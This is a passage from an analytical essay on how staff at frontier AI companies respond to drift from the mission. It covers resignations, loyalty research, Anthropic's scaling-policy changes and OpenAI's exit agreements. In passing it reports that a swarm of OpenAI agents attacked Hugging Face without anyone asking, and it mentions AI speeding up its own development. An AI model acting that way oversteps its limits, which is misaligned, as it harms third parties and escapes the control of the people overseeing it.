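| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | A statement that Anthropic remains free to pause; a power for its trust to request outside review; revised danger levels |

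Anthropic gave practical reasons for the second version. It said it had drawn on a year's experience and on risk management in other high-consequence industries. It had also broken its own rules in small ways, such as finishing one set of tests three days late, and concluded it needed more flexibility.

The February 2026 rewrite was far more important. Anthropic said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger level, because its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge while longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that no company could achieve on its own some of the security it had envisaged for later models. Finally, it argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

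This is the argument "if I do not build it, someone worse will", applied to a company. It is stronger for a company than for a recruit, because Anthropic's withdrawal would change who leads the field. It also helps explain why many employees might accept the new policy without feeling that they had given anything up. Someone who joined because they believed a careful developer should stay at the frontier had already accepted its main premise. But anyone who joined because Anthropic had promised to stop if necessary lost that reason when the company changed its policy.

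Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that the situation the company fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up its commitment to pause before anyone had tested it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments". He also complains that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

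Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They had never thought a pause likely, and the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards. They point out that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would probably break. But they fault Anthropic for letting people believe that the commitment was binding, and they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

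This evidence suggests that Anthropic's promises drifted more than its current practices. Losing the promise to stop could still be serious, because it was meant for a future in which stopping would be very expensive.

Anthropic's choice of investors shows commercial pressure more directly. In a message to staff that leaked to Wired in July 2025, Amodei said the company would seek money from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that he was not thrilled, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He argued that the Gulf had more than $100 billion to invest and that it would be very hard to stay at the frontier without it. Qatar's state fund invested that September. Whoever leaked the message may have been protesting, but the leak doesn't show how many colleagues objected.

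Amodei admitted the drawback instead of presenting it as a benefit, which is unusual among the decisions described here, but he still judged the money worth taking. Anthropic has also turned down business on principle, most visibly in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, so its staff have seen evidence both for and against drift from the mission.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left on 9 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy appeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* links his exit to the company's growing commercialisation, including its money from authoritarian governments and its defence work. His own letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, is much less specific. He writes that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that people at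 the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in wider society. He also praised his colleagues' kindness and integrity, wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, and hoped to study poetry. He did not name a decision that made him leave. He mentioned two internal documents that explain his concerns in more detail, one of them about internal transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. The letter is good evidence that a senior safety researcher felt the pressure, but it does little to establish where that pressure came from.

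### Google's pledge on weapons

Google withdrew a promise that its own staff had helped bring about. In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company published principles that listed applications of AI it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Google kept a general commitment to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders reportedly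 obtained a promise that it would not put their technology to military use, so he was now defending the reversal of something he had once asked for. He may have changed his mind as the world changed. He and Manyika also had Google's commercial interests to protect, since defence contracts for cloud computing are valuable.

Some employees objected. Business Insider reported that they posted jokes on an internal message board, including one about whether they were "the baddies". Parul Koul, an engineer who led the Alphabet Workers Union, told Wired it was deeply concerning that Google had dropped the commitment without consulting its staff or the public.

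No mass resignation followed, although nearly a third of respondents to the survey by Zhang and colleagues had said they would at least threaten to resign over autonomous weapons. The comparison is imperfect because Google removed a promise and did not announce a weapon, and many of its employees do not work on AI. But a company that changes course gradually may never face its staff with a single shocking decision like the one in the survey. It can withdraw a pledge one year and sign a contract in another, and each step may seem too small to resign over.

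### What a resignation reveals about attachment

Resignations could be evidence that employees have strong faith in the mission just as easily as evidence that they are losing faith, which is how people often interpret them. Someone who never cared about the mission has no reason to leave when the company drifts from it.

Besley and Ghatak's model helps to separate the two. Let θ again be the value, in money, that an employee places on serving the mission. Let *d* be the share of that value which she thinks drift has destroyed, from 0 to 1, and let *c* be what leaving would cost her. She resigns over the mission if

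θ*d* > *c*

Suppose two employees would each lose $500,000 by leaving. An idealist who values the mission at $2 million and thinks the company has abandoned 30% of it has lost $600,000, so she leaves. A colleague who values it at $100,000 stays even if he thinks the company has abandoned it completely. Her resignation shows that she was strongly attached to the mission, but his decision to stay reveals almost nothing about how attached he is. This calculation leaves out any hope of changing the company from within, which could keep a strong believer in the job.

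When idealists resign, they show that their attachment was strong, but their departure lowers the average among the remaining staff. If 20 of a company's 100 employees would score 9 out of 10 for attachment and the other 80 would score 4, the average is 5. If ten of the most committed resign, it falls to about 4.6, although nobody's feelings have changed.

This reasoning assumes that people leave for the reasons they give. A public resignation on principle can bring attention, sympathy and job offers, and people leave for many other reasons. The Next Web cites a count of 12 executives who left OpenAI in 2026, including one who wanted to start something new and another with a chronic illness. But ordinary turnover can't easily account for the losses among OpenAI's safety staff in 2024. If 15% of employees normally leave in a year, about three people out of 30 would leave in eight months, whereas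 Kokotajlo counted about 14. The closure of the Superalignment team may have pushed some of them out regardless of their beliefs.

What employees do after leaving is better evidence of their motives than their farewell messages. Leike went to Anthropic and kept working on the same problem, which suggests that he had lost confidence in OpenAI but not in the mission. Anthropic also paid very well, so the move doesn't prove that he put the mission ahead of money. Kokotajlo went on to publish forecasts of AI's dangers. Sharma's plan to study poetry is harder to interpret, but he was plainly not seeking higher pay.

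Attachment to the mission can survive even dismissal. In October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The company denies punishing them for being outspoken about safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In their letter to the company's safety overseers, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that OpenAI's mission "has been central to our lives" and urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to it. They had an obvious interest in appearing loyal while contesting their dismissal, but they spent much of the letter on recommendations that could no longer benefit them as employees.

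Some employees may slowly stop caring about the mission, or come to believe that whatever helps the company must help humanity. This would be the most worrying way for attachment to weaken, but these employees don't write essays about the change, so resignations can't be used to estimate how common it is.

### Why departures change the people who stay

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that organisations become more uniform because they attract and select similar people, and those who don't fit tend to leave. At an AI developer, this would make the staff more comfortable with the company's direction each year, even if managers never tried to persuade anyone.

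Departures can also change individual minds. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority at a company and the incentives people face there shape which views seem reasonable. He was not surprised that AI companies conclude that winning the race to AGI would be good for humanity, because their incentives favour that conclusion.

Suppose 12 people in a team of 30 think their company is moving too fast. Four of them resign, and the company replaces them with people who aren't worried, leaving eight who are. Three of those eight had trusted their own judgement partly because more than a third of the team agreed with them. Now that only about a quarter do, they decide they were probably overreacting. Four resignations have reduced the number of worried people from 12 to five, and a newcomer who asks around will hear that few people are concerned.

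People who leave also take knowledge with them. A safety researcher who has spent two years looking for a model's faults knows which tests the company skipped and which promises it made. Her replacement may read the same reports without knowing what is missing. Those who stay have to explain their choice to themselves, and it is more comfortable to conclude that a former colleague was naive or impatient than that she was right and they should have left too.

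But a resignation can have the opposite effect if it gives colleagues new information or shows them that a respected person shares their doubts. When Leike resigned, he told everyone who remained at OpenAI, "I believe you can 'ship' the cultural change that's needed." Kokotajlo had friends who continued safety work there after the Superalignment team closed. Two years later, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition on slowing the pace of AI development, according to Korbak and his co-authors. That is about 9% of the staff, so concern persisted at the company after the departures of 2024, either because worried employees had stayed or because new ones had joined.

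## Does belief in the mission lead people to speak up, stay silent or leave?

Belief in the mission could lead an employee who thinks the company has gone wrong to object, keep quiet or leave. It gives her a reason to object, but also a reason to protect a company she thinks the world needs. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger at a frontier AI developer. Older theory and studies of other workplaces offer some guidance, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is an unusually well-documented case.

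### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman began *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) by asking why Nigeria's railways had not improved in response to competition from lorries, which were taking their freight even on very long routes. He argued that the customers who minded most about bad service had already switched to lorries, leaving few who would complain, and that the state covered the railways' losses. He concluded that easy exit can weaken voice by removing the people who would have used it best.

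Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. The safety researchers who resigned that year understood the problems with the company's safety work better than almost anyone, and after they left, fewer people there could argue about those problems in detail.

In Hirschman's account, loyalty can counteract this problem because a loyal member is reluctant to leave and so has a reason to try voice first. But voice is also more effective when exit is possible. Managers can safely ignore a researcher who would never leave, and they have no chance to respond to one who resigns as soon as she has doubts. They have most reason to listen to someone who is loyal enough to stay and argue but might eventually leave.

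Loyalty can also keep people quiet. Hirschman observed that organisations often encourage loyalty to discourage complaints as well as departures. He also expected that people who had given up a lot to join a group would be slow to notice its decline, because noticing would mean admitting a mistake. He thought they would fight harder than others once they did notice.

Hirschman's idea of public evils, which affect people whether or not they belong to the organisation producing them, fits AI developers especially well. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone doesn't become any safer by resigning, so she may decide to stay and prevent the worst. Hirschman saw a trap in this reasoning. The more dangerous the organisation becomes, the more important it seems to stay, so someone who reasons this way consistently will find it hardest to leave when the organisation is behaving at its worst.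 The alternative he described was to resign and fight the organisation from outside.

### Two predictions about loyal members

Hirschman did not say when loyal members will speak up rather than keep quiet. Later research on organisational identification supports two very different answers.

The psychologist Dominic Packer gave a hopeful answer in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008). In his normative conflict model, members' responses depend on how strongly they identify with a group and whether they see a conflict between what it does and what it ought to do. Members who see no conflict go along with the group. Those who see one but identify weakly tend to disengage or leave. Strongly identified members dissent if they think the group is harming itself, because they want it to do better and will put up with some unpleasantness to help it improve.

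In *Loyal Deviance* (2010), Packer and Chasteen tested the model on students. Students who identified strongly with their group were more willing to challenge one of its norms after thinking about how the norm harmed the group. Thinking about how it harmed individuals did not have the same effect.

Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell give a reason for pessimism in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010). They surveyed employed adults about acts that would help their employer at someone else's expense, such as misrepresenting the truth to make the company look good or hiding damaging information from the public. Employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more willing to do such things, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. An employee who feels that the company has been good to her, and that decent people repay what they owe, may see lying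 for it as repayment.

This condition matters for AI developers because they treat their staff very generously. If the finding carries over, the employees most likely to cover up for a company are those who both see themselves as part of it and feel indebted to it. But Umphress and her colleagues asked people what they would be willing to do, and some might act differently in practice, either because they lost the nerve to hide information or because they were pressured into hiding it.

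The two predictions are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm. Packer's loyal dissenter thinks the group is hurting itself, while the employees Umphress and her colleagues describe think they are helping it. Suppose a company wants to hide a failed safety test from a regulator. An engineer who identifies with the company may object if she expects the truth to come out and cause a scandal. If she expects the secret to hold, the same loyalty may lead her to help keep it, because any harm would then fall on the public and not the company.

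### Zookeepers, online workers and civil servants

People can also be devoted to their work without identifying much with their employer. For *The Call of the Wild* (2009), Bunderson and Thompson interviewed zookeepers and then surveyed 982 keepers at 157 zoos. Zookeeping is dirty and poorly paid, but many felt they were born to do it. Those with a stronger sense of calling found their work more meaningful and important. They were also more likely to see it as a moral duty, and to give up pay, free time and comfort for it.

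The keepers' sense of duty made them easier to exploit, because managers knew that they would not abandon the animals. It also made them more watchful for signs that the zoo was neglecting the duty they thought it owed the animals. A calling can therefore make people more critical of their employer and less able to leave.

A safety researcher who feels responsible for a model's behaviour may be in a similar position, although she is much richer and can easily find another job. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show that a calling caused the vigilance. Keepers who were already conscientious may have been more likely to describe their work as a calling.

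List and Momeni found in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017) that a company's charitable giving can make its workers more likely to cheat it. They set up a company, hired more than 3,000 people for short jobs and told only some of them about the company's giving. About 20% more workers shirked their main task when they were told. For example, if 10 in 100 workers would have shirked without hearing about the giving, about 12 in 100 would have done so after hearing about it.

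List and Momeni explain this result by moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. A worker who has just helped a charity, if only by working for a generous company, may feel entitled to cut corners. In an experiment by Hedblom, Hickman and List, a social message attracted more productive applicants. The two results are compatible, because a good cause can attract better workers and also make some of the people already at work behave worse.

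The misconduct in this experiment hurt the company, so the experiment provides no evidence that a mission leads employees to deceive the public. It does suggest how someone at an AI developer might excuse a small lapse, such as signing off on a test she hasn't read properly, by telling herself that her job as a whole benefits humanity. But the workers were doing a short task for a stranger, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on people who have devoted years to a cause.

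*The Power of Moral Concerns in Predicting Whistleblowing Decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analyzed a survey of about 42,000 United States federal employees. Those who gave more weight to fairness relative to loyalty were more likely to report wrongdoing, even after allowing for other features of the person and the workplace. However, people who had blown the whistle might have described themselves as fair-minded afterwards to justify it.

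An earlier set of experiments by the same three researchers, *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013), helps with that problem. People who had just written about the importance of fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people who had written about loyalty. An organisation may therefore affect whether its staff report wrongdoing through the values it encourages them to think about. A company that constantly praises teamwork and trust could make reporting feel like betrayal, even if it never explicitly discourages it.

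### What the employee is loyal to

Much of the apparent disagreement among these studies arises because they examined loyalty to different things. The zookeepers cared about animals and judged the zoo by that standard. Umphress and her colleagues measured attachment to the organisation itself. In the whistleblowing research, loyalty mainly meant standing by one's colleagues and employer. A single measure of "commitment" would combine these feelings, although they can lead to opposite behaviour.

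The table shows how, based on the research, we would expect employees to behave in two invented situations, depending on whether they are loyal to the mission, the company or the leader. Nobody has tested these predictions at an AI company.

| Main loyalty | Leaders skip a safety test to launch before a rival | Leaders start a public feud that drives away customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mission | Objects, unless she thinks that beating the rival makes the world safer | Objects only if losing customers weakens the company's safety work |
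| The company | Accepts it, unless she expects a scandal | Objects, because the feud harms the company |
| The leader | Trusts the leader's judgement | Takes the leader's side |

The first prediction for the mission-minded employee has an exception. If she believes humanity's safety depends on her company staying ahead, she will approve of almost everything a company loyalist would. Her attachment to the mission then stops being an independent check on the company, even though it may be sincere. So whether idealists challenge their leaders depends less on how strongly they believe in the mission than on whether they think it could succeed without the company.

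The three loyalties don't explain every case. The workers in List and Momeni's study had little time to become loyal to anything, and their misconduct probably had more to do with how they saw themselves. Packer's model also allows for a member who sees the harm and cares about the group but says nothing because she thinks dissent would make matters worse. At AI developers, the most respectable version of this reasoning is that an employee should save her influence for later.

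### Staying quiet to keep influence

Managers may come to see an employee who objects as difficult and stop inviting her to the meetings where they make the most important decisions. Suppose a researcher thinks that speaking up today has a 10% chance of preventing a harm of size 10, for an expected benefit of 1. But if she speaks up, she will lose her place at a meeting next year about a much more dangerous model, where she would have a 5% chance of preventing a harm of size 100, for an expected benefit of 5. By this estimate, she does more good by keeping quiet today.

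This calculation is sound if its estimates are right. It works best for someone who has unusual access and a particular decision in mind, and whose colleagues are already raising the smaller problem. A junior engineer who won't be at next year's meeting has much less influence to save.

But she can make the same calculation next year, because there will always be a more powerful model to come and so a reason to wait. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the American government, called this the "effectiveness trap" in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Officials who doubted the war repeatedly kept quiet so that they would remain effective. Those who did object often became accepted as house dissenters, and their colleagues listened politely and could then feel that they had considered the other side. Hirschman used Thomson's account to show how an organisation can tame dissent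 when nobody believes that the critics will resign.

The calculation also goes wrong when everyone makes it. Imagine 20 people at a meeting who all privately think a launch is too risky. Their manager would change her mind if five of them objected, but would dismiss a single objector as a worrier. Each of the 20 expects the others to say nothing, so each correctly concludes that speaking up alone would achieve nothing and make her look like a worrier. The manager takes their silence as agreement, and so does each of the 20, who leaves thinking that hardly anyone shares her doubts.

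A company can therefore act recklessly even if every one of its employees is responsible. Financial incentives make this more likely, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so they lose the same amount of money in a global catastrophe as in a bankruptcy. Suppose racing ahead gives a company a 90% chance of being worth $1 trillion and a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, while going slowly gives it an 80% chance of the same value and a 20% chance of bankruptcy. Racing has an expected value of $900 billion and going slowly $800 billion, so on financial grounds the company should race, even though almost any employee would rather risk bankruptcy.

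A company can race against its employees' wishes without anyone plotting to make that happen. It may hire people who worry less, perhaps unintentionally, because worried applicants seem a poor fit or never apply. It can divide a project so that few people see the whole danger. It can also replace employees who refuse to do something, one at a time, although it could not replace all of them at once. Even a single refusal causes some delay, because a replacement takes time to find and may be less skilled.

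Many employees who accept a risky launch would say they don't oppose it, because it helps keep a good company alive. They think a bankrupt company can't test dangerous models, publish safety research or argue for sensible laws, and that whoever replaced it would do less of this work. Their view is reasonable if the company uses its strength in those ways. But an employee who holds it should be able to name something useful the company did with the strength it gained from the last launch.

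Insiders also reply that they do win changes, and some evidence supports them. OpenAI researchers told Curi that they had helped to soften the company's stance on regulation, though the company gave a different explanation. Google's staff got a pledge on weapons in 2018, but it lasted less than seven years. Many successes would never become public, because a researcher who persuades her manager to run one more test has no reason to announce it. Researchers who resign in despair may well write about it, so outsiders probably underestimate what employees achieve by staying.

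Even so, the known successes concern how a company builds or sells AI, so someone who stays to improve testing may have good prospects. Those who stay in the hope of stopping the race have no precedent, because employees are not known to have persuaded any frontier developer to stop building more capable models.

An employee who stays silent can't easily tell whether she is saving her influence or just avoiding an unpleasant conversation. As a safeguard, she could write down in advance which decision she is saving her influence for, what would make her resign, and by what date she expects to have changed something. If she gives the list to a friend outside the company, she will find it harder to change it without anyone noticing.

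### Jacob Coxon leaves

Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

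Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not call it fake. In Coxon's view, these people saw the dangers clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make such decisions alone, and said he was leaving the industry.

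Coxon said of Anthropic that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). This is the exception in the table above. He was describing colleagues who believed in the mission and thought it required Anthropic to stay in front, so their idealism gave them a reason to keep racing. He thought the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

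Coxon also accused senior executives and researchers of using sensible-sounding phrases with the press while being afraid in private. "I hear the same people express fear privately", he wrote in a passage reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). If he was right, these people voiced their fears inside the company but softened them in public.

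The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Five days later, the first post had 169 million views. By paddo's count, that was about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 post announcing his resignation from OpenAI, while Mrinank Sharma's post announcing his resignation from Anthropic had reached about a million.

Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the public had changed more than the message had. By September, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and solved a famous mathematical problem, so people outside the industry were more ready to worry. paddo gives more credit to Coxon's former colleagues, because several of them publicly confirmed what he had said. The two explanations are compatible, but only the second is about employees speaking up. Current employees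 can prove what people inside believe, which someone who has left can no longer do.

Critics questioned Coxon's experience and motives. He had worked at Anthropic for four months at most, and he left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends him against false claims about his career, noting that he had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly at OpenAI. Marcus rejects the prediction of human extinction by 2030 and thinks parts of the thread were speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. But he considers Coxon a useful witness to what people at these companies think.

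Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, gives a more hostile account, alleging that Coxon feared AI long before he joined either company and timed his exit for publicity with help from a network of like-minded people. There was clearly some planning, since paddo reports that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Such planning is normal for anyone who wants a resignation to attract attention, and it is little evidence of whether the warning is true.

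If Goertzel is right about the earlier fears, Coxon already feared AI when he went to work on it and later decided that he could not justify staying. He would have changed his mind about whether working inside did any good, rather than discovered the danger on the job. Every argument for keeping influence assumes that working inside does some good.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World objects that AI companies need worried researchers to raise these issues internally and that Coxon might have done more good by staying. This would be more convincing if he had held a senior safety post. He was new and worked in pretraining, so he probably had little say over the company's strategy, and most of his work would have made models more capable. By leaving, he gave up a little influence inside Anthropic for a very large audience outside it, though he could use that audience only once.

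### Evan Hubinger stays

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc also quotes his view that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has neither a plan for aligning superintelligence nor a clear path towards one.

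The person responsible for this work needed some courage to say in public that it was not on track. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", paddo reports. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff said in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down. Mowshowitz described the episode as a preference cascade, in which people reveal opinions they have been hiding once they see others do so. The 20 silent people in the imaginary meeting need to see someone else speak up, and Coxon's resignation may have given them that example.

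But only a handful of named people spoke, from two companies with about 10,000 employees between them. We also can't tell how many of them had been hiding their views. Researchers on safety teams often discuss the risk of extinction openly, so for some, resigning may just have given them a larger audience.

Hubinger endorsed only Coxon's claim about what people at Anthropic believe. He did not say that the company was acting irresponsibly or that it should stop. Anthropic's chief executive also warns of catastrophe, so an employee who says that AI could kill everyone isn't dissenting. Dissent there means saying that the company should do something its leaders have refused to do, such as stop training more capable models.

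People who believe AI is extremely dangerous can feel almost obliged to stay. If Hubinger's work lowers the chance of extinction by just 0.01 percentage points, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation in a world of eight billion people, which hardly any other job could match. But his presence could also reassure the public or his colleagues and so raise the chance by the same amount, which would mean 800,000 more deaths in expectation. Such a small effect is impossible to measure, so someone in his position has to rely on judgement about whether he is helping, and he has strong personal reasons to conclude that he is.

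Stanciuc thinks the two men weighed the same reasoning and reached different conclusions. Coxon decided that fear of a less careful rival didn't justify continuing to work, while Hubinger decided that it did and was honest about the danger. They may have cared equally about the mission. In Packer's model, members who see a conflict but identify weakly with their group tend to leave. This is another possible explanation, since Coxon had had only a few months to come to identify with Anthropic, but we can't test it without knowing how each man felt about the company.

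Coxon's resignation also drew an audience that Hubinger would probably not have reached with an ordinary post, and Hubinger's position as a current employee gave Coxon's claims a credibility that a former employee could not supply. Exit seems to have helped those who stayed to be heard in this case, whereas Hirschman mostly treated it as a loss to voice.

### What Amodei accepted

According to paddo, Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." By 12 September he had published an essay calling for a slower pace, which PBS News quoted in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

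In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared a more capable swarm could cause catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

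Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

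So Amodei accepted much of Coxon's account of the danger but not his possible remedy. paddo argues that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing", and that Amodei simply restated the reasoning Coxon had resigned over. That is too harsh, because letting outsiders watch a company's training work is a real concession. Still, a chief executive's agreement can make dissent harder. An employee who says AI is dangerous will hear that the chief executive thinks so too, and she then has to make the harder argument about what the company should do.

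The resignation probably did not lead to the essay. Only four days separated them, and paddo describes a coordinated launch involving four chief executives, which must have taken some preparation. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing or how many people read it. Employees who had been arguing for a slower pace inside Anthropic may have contributed more, but there is no public record of those conversations.

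In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) explains why he still won't stop building AI. He rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how companies build it. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. He also says that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That decision depends on what the company's leaders believe, so an employee who thinks Anthropic should already have stopped can only try to persuade them or leave.

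The second essay also contained firmer commitments. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days across the industry. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, so investors evidently did not expect the delays to harm the company much.

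Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Anthropic's waits would then total 84 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. The proposed legal minimum would add 360 to 540 days, which is at least in the right range. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because people and older models could continue the research during the waits.

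Others outside the company want what Coxon suggested. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. An Anthropic employee who agrees with Lifland can welcome both of Amodei's concessions and still think the company is doing the wrong thing.

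## How do shares and career prospects affect willingness to speak?

An employee who thinks her company is behaving dangerously may have financial and career reasons to keep quiet. Most of her savings may be in the company's shares, and most of her possible future employers may be its rivals. Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing staff a more direct reason by threatening to take back shares they had already earned.

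### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. They could not acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to a Vox report that Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

Companies usually offer something extra, such as severance pay, in return for a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI instead threatened to take away what people already had. An employment lawyer told Vox that this was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

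According to Vox's follow-up article, which Hasnain quotes, the separation letter gave people with vested shares 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep the shares. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* describes other documents that gave the company almost unlimited power to take back former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. The power to block sales was a serious threat in itself, because someone shut out of the company's tender offers might own shares worth a fortune and be unable to sell any of them.

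Vox published its first article on the agreements in May 2024, the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Sam Altman apologised the next day. He wrote, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

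Vox then found Kwon's signature on a separation letter that spelled out the threat, and Altman's on April 2023 papers for the holding company that managed employees' equity. The signatures don't prove that either man knew, because executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. But the letter stated the condition in one plain sentence, and OpenAI had used the provision for about five years.

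On 23 May the company told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). *openai fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether everyone had received the message, because people who were still bound could not say so. More than 500 former employees were bound by the agreements and only five were publicly confirmed as released, according to another LessWrong post cited by AIWI, a Berlin organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Most of the others may have seen no reason to announce their release.

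The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the policy, but we can't take former employees' silence while it applied as a sign that they were satisfied with the company.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo risked

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later counted the departures from OpenAI's safety teams, refused to sign. AIWI puts the vested equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Losing it would have left the family with about $350,000.

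If he thought there was a 10% chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, his average loss from refusing was $200,000. But for most people, a small chance of losing nearly everything is worse than a certain loss of the average amount. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person, so going from $1 million to $2 million matters as much as going from $2 million to $4 million. On that assumption, the 10% risk was as bad for the family as a certain loss of about $407,000. For someone with the same $2 million at stake and another $50 million in the bank, it would have been as bad as a certain loss of about $204,000.

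Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's vested shares may well be true, but it doesn't show that the threat was harmless. If nearly everyone signs, a company rarely has to carry out a threat like this.

Kokotajlo said at the time that refusing to sign had cost him a lot of money, according to Neowin. If OpenAI kept its later promise, he did not lose his vested shares after all. He also said that documents he had signed when he joined still limited what he could say. His case shows that at least one employee would risk most of his family's wealth to be free to criticise the company, but not how many of those who signed had criticisms.

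### Stock options and accounting fraud

Equity could discourage criticism even without a contract, because bad news lowers its value. The best-known evidence comes from companies that misreported their accounts. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied the stock options that such companies gave to ordinary employees. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $50 and the share trades at $60, the option is worth at least $10. If a scandal then cuts the share price by 20%, to $48, a shareholder loses a fifth of the value of her shares, but the option is no longer worth using.

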